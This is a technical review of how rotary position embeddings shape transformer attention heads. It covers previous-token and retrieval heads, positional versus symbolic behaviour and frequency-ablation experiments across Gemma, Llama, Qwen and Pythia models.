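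The margins are more than large enough for the softmax to strongly favor the intended token. The previous-token head's smallest margin over the current token is about 10.6, which gives the previous token roughly 40,000 times the current token's weight.

Barbero and colleagues call Gemma's solution "strikingly similar" to their construction. The diagonal heads resemble it in that their queries and keys are well aligned, but alignment at offset 0 doesn't show that all tokens share one vector. In the layer 1 head, the upper bound varies fourfold between tokens, so at least the vectors' lengths are not constant. A token's query could also match its own key because of the token's content, and a NoPE head could use such a match until a token repeated. But matching by content doesn't need fast planes, so the strong use of them makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

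The description is too strong for the previous-token head. Two random vectors with 256 coordinates would typically reach only about 6 percent of the bound, so 18 to 45 percent is a real alignment, but it is far from the construction's 100 percent. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger gap here than for the diagonal heads, because this head has to learn the one-step turn in every plane. The percentages are also approximate, because they seem to have calculated the bound with each token's own key instead of the previous token's. They list a bound even for the first token, which has no previous token.

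Gemma's head also separates the current token from the previous one more sharply, relative to its peak score, than the construction can. In the construction, the current token always scores at least 54 percent as much as the previous one, because no plane turns by more than 1 radian per token and $\cos 1 = 0.54$. In Gemma's head, the current token scores at most 24 percent as much, and for one token its score is negative.

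Opposed vectors in the slow planes could explain both differences. Suppose that aligned fast planes contribute 60 percent of the upper bound at offset 1, and that opposed slow planes subtract 30 percent at every nearby offset. The previous token's score is then 30 percent of the bound, and the current token's is about 2 percent if the fast planes all turn by about 1 radian per token. The subtraction has little effect on how the softmax divides attention among nearby tokens, because it lowers all their scores by about the same amount. So a head could follow the construction closely in its fast planes and still fall far short of the bound. The published scores aren't enough to determine whether Gemma's head works this way, but comparing the query's and key's angles plane by plane would test it directly.

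Llama 3.1 8B also has a diagonal head, in its last layer. The model's heads share keys in groups of four, and only the diagonal head in this group has queries that are clearly longer in the fast planes. The evidence is weaker for Llama because Barbero and colleagues give the lengths but don't compare them with the upper bound.

It is unclear why a model would learn a diagonal head. The residual stream already carries each token's vector forward, and Barbero and colleagues say a diagonal head behaves in principle like another residual connection. They leave the question open and suggest the pattern may be a training "bug". However, the head multiplies the token's vector by its value and output matrices, so it adds a transformed version of the vector, which need not be a copy.

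### How different tokens get the same query and key

The construction assumes that all queries are identical and all keys are identical, although different tokens have different vectors in the residual stream. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this assumption in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected heads whose average attention weight at one fixed offset was at least 0.1 across 500 texts of 6,000 tokens. All three models had such heads for offsets below 5.

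For each head, Cheng and colleagues measured the share of the queries' total squared length that lay along a single direction before RoPE rotated them, and did the same for the keys. In each model, the average share for these heads was above 90 percent for the queries, the keys or both. Neither the residual-stream vectors nor the weight matrices were nearly as concentrated along one direction, so the concentration comes from combining the two. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, token embeddings have a large component in common, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep it while discarding most of the rest. Cheng and colleagues attribute the concentration in Qwen2.5 mainly to a learned constant vector that the model adds to every query and key.

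A simple way to implement the construction with ordinary weights is to use a component $u$ that all tokens share. The head needs $W_Q u = \psi$ and $W_K u$ equal to $\psi$ rotated by one step. The construction assumes that both the query and the key are nearly constant. The trained heads satisfy this only partly, because having one nearly constant doesn't guarantee that the other is. If the keys vary with content, the heights and phases of the waves vary too.

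A second experiment used texts of randomly chosen tokens. Most of the heads kept at least half of their average weight at the fixed offset, and many put more weight there than they did on ordinary text. In random text, one token gives no information about the next, so content can't explain why a head keeps attending to offset 1.

Barbero and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can find such a head in a simplified model with two layers and one head in each, where gradient descent produces a first-layer head that puts nearly all its attention on the previous token. They fix most of the model's weights in advance. They also assume that all tokens share a component and that the sum of the relevant cosines is close to a pulse, meaning that it is high at the target and nearly constant everywhere else.

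Standard RoPE frequencies satisfy the pulse condition only roughly. One token away from the target, every cosine is at least 0.54. Further away, the fast planes' cosines take both signs and partly cancel. Cheng and colleagues plotted the sums for the planes that contribute most in the three real models and found a shape consistent with a pulse. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that training finds the construction, although the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these models.

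Using a much lower threshold, they also found heads in Llama and Qwen that favour fixed offsets between 500 and 5,000, with average weights of around 0.001. They regard these as long-range versions of the same mechanism. Du and colleagues argue that some such patterns are by-products of repeating rotations. Both accounts involve constant vectors and waves that line up, so a distant line in the attention grid isn't enough to tell whether the model benefits from it. Testing that requires removing the line and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

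### Does the turn between query and key matter?

Attention patterns show where a head looks, but the construction makes a more specific claim: the key's angle is ahead of the query's. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested whether previous-token heads depend on this difference in three RoPE models. The test splits each plane's wave into two parts:

$$|q||k|\cos(\omega r + \phi) = |q||k|\big(\cos\phi\,\cos\omega r - \sin\phi\,\sin\omega r\big)$$

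The cosine part is the same at offsets $r$ and $-r$, but the sine part changes sign, so only the sine part distinguishes a token before the query from one equally far after it. The construction sets $\phi = -\omega$, so the fastest plane scores 1 at offset 1 and 0.54 at offset 0. Without its sine part, its score at offset 1 would fall to 0.29 while its score at offset 0 stayed the same, and the current token would outscore the previous one.

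Li deleted the sine part in one head at a time and measured the loss on induction, which needs a previous-token head:

| Model | Head with the largest effect | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Layer 5, head 2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Layer 1, head 11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 14, head 26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In each model, the head with the largest effect was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. For the Pythia-410m head, Li also plotted the average score against the offset. The curve peaked at offset 1 before the change and was much flatter there afterwards. Changing most other heads, including other strong previous-token heads, barely affected induction, perhaps because several heads can do the same job.

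These results support the construction more directly than the comparison with the upper bound does, because they show that particular heads depend on a difference in angle. They don't show that the difference equals one step of rotation in every plane. Pythia also rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates, so its heads have fewer planes to combine than Gemma's.

The angle difference and the attention to the previous token develop together during training. Li tracked the heads that became previous-token heads in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m across training checkpoints. Between steps 512 and 1,000, their score for attending to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95. Over the same interval, the sine part's share of their rotated query-key weights rose from among the lowest in the model to the top tenth, and neither change clearly came first.

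Li then trained small two-layer models with a penalty that drove the sine part to zero. The models still learned induction, although it took about 1.4 times as long, and they still formed a previous-token head. Its score curve had a different shape but also peaked at offset 1. A curve that is symmetric in the offset can do this by peaking at both 1 and −1, because the causal mask removes the second peak. Such a curve needs a dip at offset 0, which planes with opposed queries and keys can produce. RoPE models usually learn a turn between query and key, and they learned induction faster with it in these experiments, but a head can attend to the previous token without it.

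## Which attention heads rely on which rotary frequencies?

Previous-token heads depend on fast-rotating planes, but most heads have other functions. Averaged over the heads of a layer, queries and keys have the largest norms in the slow planes, and heads that attend to particular content depend on those planes most. Researchers have shown this by measuring vectors, rearranging prompts and deleting planes from trained heads. Their results agree about the slow planes but seem to conflict about the fastest ones.

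### How long are queries and keys in each plane?

The lengths of the query and the key in a plane limit how much that plane can contribute to a score, so Barbero and colleagues used length as a sign of how much each plane could matter. They ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations, measured the lengths of the queries and keys in each head's 128 planes, and averaged them over the 16 heads in each layer.

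In every layer, the vectors were much longer in the slow planes than in the rest. Their lengths in the fast planes were noticeable mainly in the first and last layers. Barbero and colleagues examined each head in the first layer and found that heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of fast planes, especially in the keys. These are the diagonal head and the previous-token head that resemble the one-step construction. Long vectors in the fastest planes were a reliable sign of positional heads in this model.

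Many heads have a few narrow bands of planes with long vectors, separated by planes with short ones, so the lengths don't rise smoothly towards the slowest-rotating planes. Barbero and colleagues conjecture that heads use these bands as channels for matching certain kinds of query with certain kinds of key. The pattern of query vector lengths was much the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic as for Shakespeare.

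Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern. Another reason to attribute the pattern to RoPE is that, without rotation, a head could swap any two pairs of coordinates in both its queries and keys without changing its scores, so nothing would make the same end of the vector longer across layers. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the score from a fast plane changes so much with small shifts in position that it behaves like noise for most purposes, and that training therefore shrinks the vectors there.

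Llama 3.1 8B, which uses a base of 500,000, also has its longest queries and keys in slow planes. The bands start at a frequency of about 0.0006 in Gemma and 0.0003 in Llama, or periods of roughly 10,000 and 23,000 tokens. A larger base thus gives a model more planes that are slow enough to use this way.

However, the lengths of a query and key in a plane only set an upper limit on how much that plane can add to the attention score. If the two vectors are perpendicular in the plane, it adds nothing, no matter how long they are. A plane can also add a lot to the scores without affecting attention. For example, if it adds 20 to the score of every key, the softmax weights don't change. Averages over a layer can hide a single unusual head, as they do in the first layer. We also can't tell from a long vector in a slow plane what the head uses it for.

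### What happens when tokens trade places?

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) classifies heads by how they respond when the token vectors in a text change positions. Let $a_{kj}$ be the score between the last token's query and the vector of token $k$ if that vector were at position $j$. The scores in the actual text are $a_{11}$, $a_{22}$ and so on, excluding the last token's score with itself.

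A head acts positionally on a text if $a_{kj} = a_{jj}$ for all $k$ and $j$, so that the score at a position is the same whichever token is there. It acts symbolically if $a_{kj} = a_{kk}$ for all $k$ and $j$, so that each token has the same score at every position. A NoPE head acts symbolically on every text. Any RoPE head acts positionally on a text whose keys are all identical before rotation. Because both definitions apply to a head on a particular text, the same head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another.

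A head can satisfy both conditions only if it gives every token the same score. Urrutia and colleagues call this the positional-symbolic exclusion principle, and they prove a version that also covers heads that come close to satisfying both:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_{jj}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(a_{kj} - a_{jj})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(a_{kj} - a_{kk})^2\big]$$

Here $j$ and $k$ are independent random positions. The first term on the right measures how far the head is from acting positionally, and the second measures how far it is from acting symbolically. If both are small, the scores barely vary and attention is nearly uniform.

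The proof compares two randomly chosen scores, $a_{jj}$ and $a_{kk}$, whose average squared difference is twice the variance. Going from $a_{jj}$ to $a_{kk}$ takes two steps. Putting token $k$'s vector at position $j$ gives $a_{kj}$, and moving that vector to position $k$ gives $a_{kk}$. The inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ then gives the bound's two terms, one for each step. The argument does not depend on RoPE. The theorem allows heads that are neither positional nor symbolic, because it only rules out heads that are close to both and attend selectively.

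To test trained models, Urrutia and colleagues wrote prompts with 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favorite color. Each prompt ended with the start of an answer, "Alice likes the color", and they recorded attention from the final token. They then swapped nine evenly spaced sentences in pairs and compared the average attention weight within each sentence before and after.

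Suppose the weights in blocks $i$ and $j$ are $(d_i, d_j)$ before a swap and $(d_i', d_j')$ after it. The positional score is the cosine similarity between $(d_i', d_j')$ and $(d_i, d_j)$, which equals 1 if the weights stay where they were. The symbolic score is the cosine similarity between $(d_i', d_j')$ and $(d_j, d_i)$, which equals 1 if the weights move with the sentences. Both scores are averages over swaps, and a swap counts more if its two blocks had very different weights.

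In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers tended to have high symbolic scores. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, as the theorem would suggest. Symbolic behavior was dominant when the question was about the first sentence, but positional behavior gradually became dominant as the question moved to later sentences. A single pair of scores therefore describes a head's behavior only on one kind of prompt.

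Urrutia and colleagues also calculated the scores for each plane separately, treating it as a head with only two coordinates. Slow planes had high symbolic scores and moderately fast planes had high positional scores. In the fastest planes, some heads had high scores of both kinds, which indicates nearly uniform attention. The researchers repeated the analysis on two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models.

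Head 0 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has fairly high symbolic and positional scores, shows how the planes combine. Its keys are longest in the slowest planes, which accounts for the symbolic score. They also have some length across a wide range of intermediate planes, where the head's attention stays in place when the sentences move.

A head can have high positional and symbolic scores without attending exactly uniformly. If it always gives one block twice the weight of another, whatever the blocks contain, its positional score for that pair is 1 and its symbolic score is 0.8. At a ratio of ten to one, the symbolic score falls to 0.2. The theorem concerns differences between attention scores before the softmax, while the published measurements are cosine similarities between average weights after it, so the theorem explains the measurements only approximately.

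### Are the fastest planes positional or unused?

Barbero and colleagues tie positional heads to the fastest planes, but Urrutia and colleagues find positional behavior in moderately fast planes and near-uniform attention in the fastest. The design of the swapping test can explain most of this disagreement, although this is an inference from the published method that no one seems to have tested directly.

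The test can't detect attention to the previous token. It records attention only from the final "color", which follows "the" in the unfinished answer. The sentences that change places all come before the question, roughly twenty or more tokens earlier. A previous-token head would put nearly all its weight on "the", so its two scores would depend on the tiny weights left for the sentences.

Averaging over blocks also removes most of the fastest plane's wave. A sentence such as "Alice likes the color Red" has about six tokens including the line break, and the fastest plane completes a turn in 6.3. Each block therefore contains almost one full cycle, with peaks and troughs that nearly cancel. The table shows how much of each wave would survive in Gemma 2 2B, which has 128 planes and a base of 10,000:

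| Plane | Period in tokens | Height of the wave after averaging over six tokens | Turns over all 256 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 5% | 240 |
| 8 | 11 | 60% | 130 |
| 16 | 20 | 86% | 75 |
| 32 | 63 | 99% | 24 |
| 64 | 628 | 100% | 2.4 |
| 127 (slowest) | about 58,000 | 100% | 0.03 |

These figures apply to scores, while the test averages attention weights, but the weights behave similarly unless the plane's contribution is large. The fastest planes look uniform whether or not the head responds to position within a sentence. The slowest planes hardly rotate over the whole prompt, so only content can make a difference there. In planes of intermediate speed, the wave remains after averaging and differs from block to block. Urrutia and colleagues found positional behavior in these intermediate planes.

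A simpler reason applies to most heads. If the queries and keys are short in the fast planes, as they were on average in Gemma 7B, each of those planes adds almost nothing to the attention scores. Taken alone, such a plane gives every token almost the same weight and gets high scores of both kinds. So near-uniform attention in a fast plane may just mean that the head doesn't use it.

For attention to the previous token, the evidence favors Barbero and colleagues. Li measured how much of each head's sine part, which distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones, lies in fast planes. Across the heads of Llama-3-8B, this measure correlated at 0.68 with attention to the previous token. Urrutia and colleagues' positional heads probably have a broader function, such as favoring one region of a long prompt.

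The width of the region a head attends to may determine which planes it needs. *AdaRoPE* (2026) trained a model with one layer and one head on synthetic texts and found that the planes it used depended on the width of the window it had to attend to. The paper relates this to Fourier analysis, in which a broad window consists mainly of low-frequency waves. A head that attends to the last few hundred tokens can therefore rely on slower planes than a previous-token head. Running the swapping test on single tokens just before the query would show whether width explains the rest of the conflict.

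### The apostrophe head

Heads can combine position and content by using different planes for each. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. In "I'm", for example, the token "m" attends to the apostrophe. When the previous token is anything else, the head attends to the start token, a marker at the beginning of every text.

The head's final scores are about 7 for an apostrophe at offset 1, about 2 for the start token, and between roughly 0 and −12 for other tokens. An apostrophe at offset 1 therefore gets about 150 times the start token's attention weight. If there is no apostrophe at that offset, the start token has the highest score.

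According to Barbero and colleagues, the fast planes detect an apostrophe at offset 1. Their evidence is that the keys have visible length in those planes, and they don't report what each fast plane contributes. They do give the vectors for one slow plane, the 119th of 128 counting from the fastest. All tokens except the start token have nearly the same query there, about $(-4.1, 11.3)$, and nearly the same key, about $(11.2, -3.5)$. The start token's key is about $(-2.5, 1.3)$. The dot products are

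$$(-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) \approx -85.5, \qquad (-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) \approx 24.9$$

for an ordinary token and the start token respectively. These numbers can't yet include the division by $\sqrt{256} = 16$, because they would be far outside the range of the final scores. After division, the plane lowers an ordinary token's score by 5.3 and raises the start token's by 1.6. The difference of 6.9 multiplies the start token's weight relative to an ordinary token by about 1,000.

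This plane gives an apostrophe the same penalty as an ordinary token, and the other planes have to overcome it. For the apostrophe to reach 7 at offset 1, they must contribute about 12, compared with at most about 5 for ordinary tokens elsewhere. The head thus has a strong default that a match in both content and position can override.

The slow plane has a period of about 31,000 tokens, so it makes only about a quarter of a turn over Gemma's context of roughly 8,000. Inserting the published vectors into the cosine formula shows how its contribution changes with distance:

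| Offset | Start token | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | −5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −6.7 |
| 4,000 | 2.1 | −8.8 |
| 8,000 | 1.3 | −6.6 |
| 12,000 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 16,000 | −1.7 | 6.3 |

Within the context length, this plane always raises the start token's attention score and lowers those of ordinary tokens. The query points slightly to one side of the start token's key at offset 0 and to the other side at offset 8,000, so the plane's contribution to the start token's score stays near its peak throughout. By 12,000 tokens the plane no longer separates the start token from equally distant ordinary ones, and by 16,000 it gives the ordinary ones much higher scores.

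Barbero and colleagues prove that in a long enough text, some arrangement of the tokens will make a head with a single rotary plane attend to the wrong token, however the head matches content. As the offset grows, the plane's angle comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so the right token's contribution is negative at some distance and a wrong token's is positive at another.

The band around this plane is an example of the long vectors that Barbero and colleagues found in slow planes throughout the model. It comes from two nearly constant vectors, each about 12 units long, which carry no information about which word a token represents. The plane distinguishes only the start token from all other tokens. It is therefore too general to say that slow planes carry meaning, since some of the length of their vectors may be there to give a head somewhere to attend when it finds no relevant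 token.

Some tasks require both position and content. Urrutia and colleagues study one in which a symbol occurs twice in a text, each time paired with a different number, and the model must return the number from the later occurrence. They prove that a simple one-head model can't solve this task if its head acts purely positionally or purely symbolically. A head with two planes can solve it. One plane doesn't rotate and contributes most to the two occurrences of the symbol. The other rotates so slowly that its contribution declines steadily with distance over the whole text, which breaks the tie in favour of the later occurrence.

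### Which planes do retrieval heads use?

Some heads, called retrieval heads, find a relevant passage thousands of tokens back and copy information from it. They have to recognize the same content at many different offsets, so we would expect them to rely on planes that turn very little.

In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) tested this by altering one plane at a time. They mainly used Qwen3-4B and checked the results on two other Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. To see whether a head needs a plane, they deleted the plane's contribution to the head's scores and measured how much the attention weights changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, to see whether the head needs the plane to track position, they kept the contribution but removed its rotation, as if every token were at offset 0.

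Heads with a strong tendency to retrieve depended mostly on slowly rotating planes. Deleting one of these planes could change their attention substantially, but stopping its rotation usually changed little, so the heads were using the plane's coordinates almost as a head without position embeddings (NoPE) would. Heads with weaker retrieval tendencies often depended on faster planes. For those planes, deletion and stopping the rotation had similar effects, so the rotation mattered.

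These deletion measurements address several limitations of using length alone. They account for the angle between query and key as well as their lengths, and they assign zero importance to a plane that adds the same amount to every score. Deleting one plane at a time can still underestimate its importance, because neighbouring planes turn at similar speeds and one may compensate for another. The evidence doesn't fully support Shi and colleagues' claim to a complete taxonomy of retrieval and positional functions, because many heads showed both patterns and the measurements don't test how attention weights affect the model's predictions.

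A band of planes marks the boundary between the two patterns. To find out what determines its location, Shi and colleagues trained three models with 380 million parameters and 32 planes per head:

| Training length in tokens | Base | Planes in the band | Periods in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 21 and 22 | 2,650 and 3,533 |
| 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 14 and 15 | 2,650 and 4,080 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | about 24 | 6,283 |

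Changing the base moved the band to different planes but left it at similar periods. Doubling the training length moved it to a plane with a period about twice as long. In all three models, planes in the band complete between half and about three-quarters of a turn over a training text. So "slow" is relative to the length of the texts a model trains on.

Gemma 7B's long vectors roughly fit this rule, since they begin at planes that make about 0.8 of a turn over 8,000 tokens. Llama 3.1's don't, because a plane with a period of 23,000 tokens makes more than five turns over the model's full context of 128,000. Shi and colleagues note that models trained in stages on progressively longer texts can have several bands, at locations that vary between layers.

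Deleting slow planes also affects what a model can recall. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid sentences such as "The secret passphrase is [random code]" in long passages from old books and asked models for the code. A head counted as a retrieval head if the token it attended to most was often in the hidden sentence. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 4 and 9 percent of heads qualified. Disabling all 87 retrieval heads in one model reduced its recall from 100 percent to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

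Bayram then left the heads in place and set some of their coordinates to zero. Removing the slowest 32 of 128 coordinates (16 planes) reduced recall from 100 to 18 percent. Removing 32 random coordinates reduced it only to 98 percent, and removing slow coordinates from other heads in the same layers had no effect. The results pointed in the same direction in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. According to Bayram, Chiang and Yogatama had already found in 2025 that retrieval heads needed their slow coordinates but not their fast ones to answer questions about long texts.

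In a model with 64 planes and a base of 500,000, the 16 slowest planes have periods of about 118,000 tokens or more. Bayram's recall tests used at most 4,096 tokens in most runs, and these planes turn by less than 13 degrees over that distance. The experiment therefore shows that retrieval heads store the information they match in planes that barely rotate, but not whether the small remaining rotation helps them. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that it mostly doesn't.

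Bayram concludes that a coordinate's frequency matters for recall and that its size doesn't. Bayram measured size by the norm of the coordinate's row in $W_Q$. This norm was larger in retrieval heads than in other heads in OLMo-2, smaller in Qwen2.5 and not significantly different in two Llama models. But a query's length also depends on the vectors that $W_Q$ multiplies, so slow planes could still matter to retrieval heads because these heads' queries and keys are long in those planes.

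Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, likewise argue that fast planes contribute little to retrieval, but their evidence is less direct. They took the 128-coordinate queries and keys of Qwen3 retrieval heads before rotation and trained projections that reduced each to 16 coordinates. Scores from these shorter vectors were enough to select the tokens that received most of the head's attention, so a few position-free coordinates contain most of what the head needs to find relevant text. But the projections can draw on any of the original planes, so we can't tell from this result which planes matter.

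The location of retrieval heads varies between studies. Zhou and colleagues found them almost entirely in the second half of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while Shi and colleagues found them mostly near the middle of Qwen3-4B, with few in the first or last layers. The studies also used different tests. Zhou and colleagues measured attention from a repeated passage to its earlier copy, whereas Shi and colleagues measured attention from a question to the evidence for its answer. The choice of test can greatly affect which heads are identified. When Bayram used two tests on Qwen2.5, only 22 percent of the heads selected by either test were selected by both, although the difference in size between retrieval heads and other heads had the same sign with either test.

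## What happens when a head's frequencies are changed or removed?

Most of the evidence that slow planes serve content and faster planes serve position comes from models that had every frequency available during training. A more direct test is to choose the frequencies before training and see what a head can learn with them. Researchers have done this with tiny models that have a single rotary plane and with language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The tiny models show why one frequency can't suit every task. In the larger models, similar changes have much smaller effects.

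### Training a head with a single frequency

Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and one plane. Each text had 32 tokens followed by a query token, and the vocabulary was 16 symbols and 32 integers. They trained a separate model for each of ten frequencies, which ranged from no rotation to one full turn over the 33 tokens.

Models with slow planes did badly on the index task, where the query is a number $j$ and the model has to return the symbol at position $j$. Models with faster planes did badly on the retrieval task, where the text pairs symbols with integers and the model has to return the integer paired with the query, a symbol that occurs once.

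Urrutia and colleagues prove that a purely symbolic head can't solve the index task, because swapping tokens before the query can change the symbol at position $j$ but doesn't change the head's output. They also prove that a purely positional head can't solve retrieval, because it keeps attending to the same position when the answer moves. This proof assumes that the model reads its answer directly from the head's output. In their three-token example, a feed-forward network after the head overcomes this limitation.

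A single plane can solve the index task if all keys are the same vector and the query's angle depends on the index. The score at position $i$ is then

$$A\cos\big(\omega(j - i)\big)$$

where $A$ is the peak score. The trained models found this solution, with keys that pointed in one direction and queries that fanned out by index. It relies on the query always coming at the end of a text of fixed length, so that each index corresponds to one offset. In a text five tokens longer, the same head would look five positions too late.

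The plane also has to turn at a suitable speed. If it turns slowly, neighbouring positions get almost the same score. The table shows how large $A$ must be for the target to get twice as much weight as the token next to it:

| Turns over the whole text | Radians per token | Peak score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 38 |
| 1/2 | 0.095 | 153 |
| 1/20 | 0.0095 | about 15,000 |
| 1/200 | 0.00095 | about 1.5 million |

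The head must give the target position clearly more weight than nearby positions because symbols can repeat. If a wrong symbol occurs several times near the target, its total weight can exceed that of the right one.

If the plane turns by more than $2\pi/n$ per token in a text of $n$ tokens, the wave repeats before the text ends. Two positions can then match the query equally well, or almost equally well if the period isn't a whole number of tokens. Urrutia and colleagues' experiments don't test this limit, because their fastest plane makes exactly one turn. All their planes turn slowly compared with those that previous-token heads use. The frequencies that suit the index task are closer to the boundary Shi and colleagues found in language models, where a plane makes between half and three-quarters of a turn over a training text.

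Retrieval needs much slower rotation. With 16 symbols spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring symbols are 22.5 degrees apart. If the plane turns further than that over the whole text, one symbol's key at the start can resemble another symbol's key at the end. The plane should therefore make less than a sixteenth of a turn over the text, but at that speed the index task would need a peak score of nearly 10,000 to produce the same two-to-one preference.

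Partial induction, the task of returning the integer from a symbol's last occurrence, requires both content and position. None of the single-frequency models solved it, and their accuracy fell as the frequency rose. Models with one stationary plane and one rotating plane solved it, as long as the rotation wasn't too fast.

Rotation speed is limited because the two planes' contributions to the score compete. In the stationary plane, a wrong symbol scores at least $1 - \cos 22.5° = 0.076$ less than the right one, if the peak score is 1. In the rotating plane, a distant token scores less than a nearby one by up to $1 - \cos(\omega n)$. If this penalty exceeds 0.076, a nearby wrong symbol can outscore a distant right one. Longer vectors in the stationary plane allow faster rotation.

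Urrutia and colleagues prove that two frequencies are enough, but not that one is too few. A single plane that rotates less than 1/32 of a turn over the text could in principle keep the symbols distinct and still give the later occurrence a slightly higher score. But the scores at adjacent positions would differ by at most about a thousandth of the peak score, which is probably too little for a model to learn to use.

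### Why errors depend on where the answer is

An unsuitable frequency affects some positions more than others. On the index task, models with planes that were too slow made the most errors when the answer was in the middle of the text, so accuracy plotted against position was U-shaped. On retrieval, models with planes that were too fast did best in the middle, which gave an inverted U.

The U shape arises because a target in the middle has close competitors on both sides, while a target at either end has them on only one side. If the plane makes half a turn over the text and the peak score is 10, the target gets a weight of about 0.21 at the ends and 0.12 in the middle.

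In retrieval, a query must match the same key at every distance. The best compromise is to align the two vectors when the key is in the middle of the text. If the plane makes half a turn over the text, a key at either end is a quarter turn out of alignment and adds nothing to the score. Urrutia and colleagues prove that the inverted U occurs in a simplified task with only two kinds of token.

They compare the U-shaped curve to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make poorer use of information from the middle of a long prompt. The resemblance may be superficial, because finding a fact in a prompt is more like the retrieval task, for which the toy model produces the opposite curve. Heads in language models also have dozens of planes, so one plane's errors needn't determine the result.

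### Can a rotating plane match content at any distance?

Slower rotation makes content easier to match over long distances, but only up to a point. According to Theorem 6.1 of Barbero and colleagues, a head with a single rotating plane can't always keep its attention on the right token if the text is long enough, because every token's score is positive at some distances and negative at others.

The theorem assumes a single plane, a text of unlimited length and the least favourable arrangement of tokens. Of these assumptions, the single plane matters least. With several rotating planes, the score for a given query and key is a sum of waves that averages zero over all distances, so it is still positive at some distances and negative at others. This argument fails if a plane is unrotated, because that plane's contribution has the same sign at every distance.

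Text length matters more in practice. If a query and key start out aligned in a plane, that plane's contribution to their attention score falls to zero after a quarter turn. In the slowest plane of a 128-coordinate head, a quarter turn takes about 13,600 tokens at base 10,000 and about 640,000 at base 500,000. The second distance is about five times the length of Llama 3's longest texts.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* describes a related trade-off for texts of finite length. A head may need to match content consistently across the text and also distinguish adjacent positions, but longer texts narrow the range of settings that allow both. Like the theorem, this analysis covers one head in one layer.

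### Stopping the slowest rotations

If slow planes are useful because they hardly rotate, a model should do at least as well when they don't rotate at all. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the planes, so $p = 1$ gives ordinary RoPE and $p = 0$ gives NoPE. The other planes still contribute to the score, but their contribution no longer depends on the offset.

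Planes with frequencies below about $b^{-p}$, where $b$ is the base, stop rotating, and the rest keep their original frequencies. With base 10,000, setting $p$ to 0.75 stops the planes with periods longer than about 6,300 tokens, and setting it to 0.25 stops those with periods longer than about 63 tokens.

Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models from scratch for 10,000 steps, with 512 texts of 8,192 tokens in each step. They used English Wikipedia for one set of runs and FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers, for the other. The perplexities on held-out text were:

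| Position scheme | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Fastest 75% of planes rotate | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest 25% of planes rotate | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Slowest 75% of planes rotate | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial RoPE, 75% | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |

Partial RoPE, an older method, also leaves some coordinates unrotated, but it usually spreads the full range of frequencies over the planes it rotates.

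Stopping the slowest quarter of the planes reduced perplexity by about 0.5 percent on Wikipedia and by almost nothing on FlanV2, so the slowest rotations were evidently unnecessary in these models. Even a model with only the fastest quarter rotating kept 83 percent of RoPE's advantage over NoPE on Wikipedia and 66 percent on FlanV2.

There is less evidence that the slowest planes are the best to stop. Stopping the fastest quarter also gave slightly lower perplexity than ordinary RoPE on Wikipedia, although the result on FlanV2 was worse. Barbero and colleagues report one figure per variant and no measure of variation between runs, so chance could explain some of these small differences.

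A length of 8,192 tokens is also too short to test the main reason for the change. The slowest plane turns only about 50 degrees over that distance, so stopping it changes the scores little. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger benefit on longer texts but lacked the resources to test it.

### Later tests and Gemma 4

*AdaRoPE* (2026) provides an independent comparison of several position schemes, each tested in four kinds of model trained on educational web pages. One of the schemes, which it attributes to Barbero and colleagues, sets some of RoPE's frequencies to zero. The table gives the training loss near the end of each run, where lower means better predictions. The last column is for the paper's own method.

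| Model | NoPE | RoPE | Some frequencies zero | AdaRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama design, 430M parameters | 2.740 | 2.692 | 2.686 | 2.663 |
| Qwen3 design, 430M | 2.724 | 2.671 | 2.659 | 2.656 |
| Llama design, 1.3B | 2.491 | 2.452 | 2.444 | 2.442 |
| OLMoE, 2.7B | 2.798 | 2.725 | 2.718 | 2.717 |

Setting some frequencies to zero reduced the loss in all four models, by 0.006 to 0.012. Barbero and colleagues' Wikipedia result corresponds to a reduction of about 0.005, so both studies found a small benefit. On seven tests of language understanding, the change raised average accuracy in two models and lowered it in the other two.

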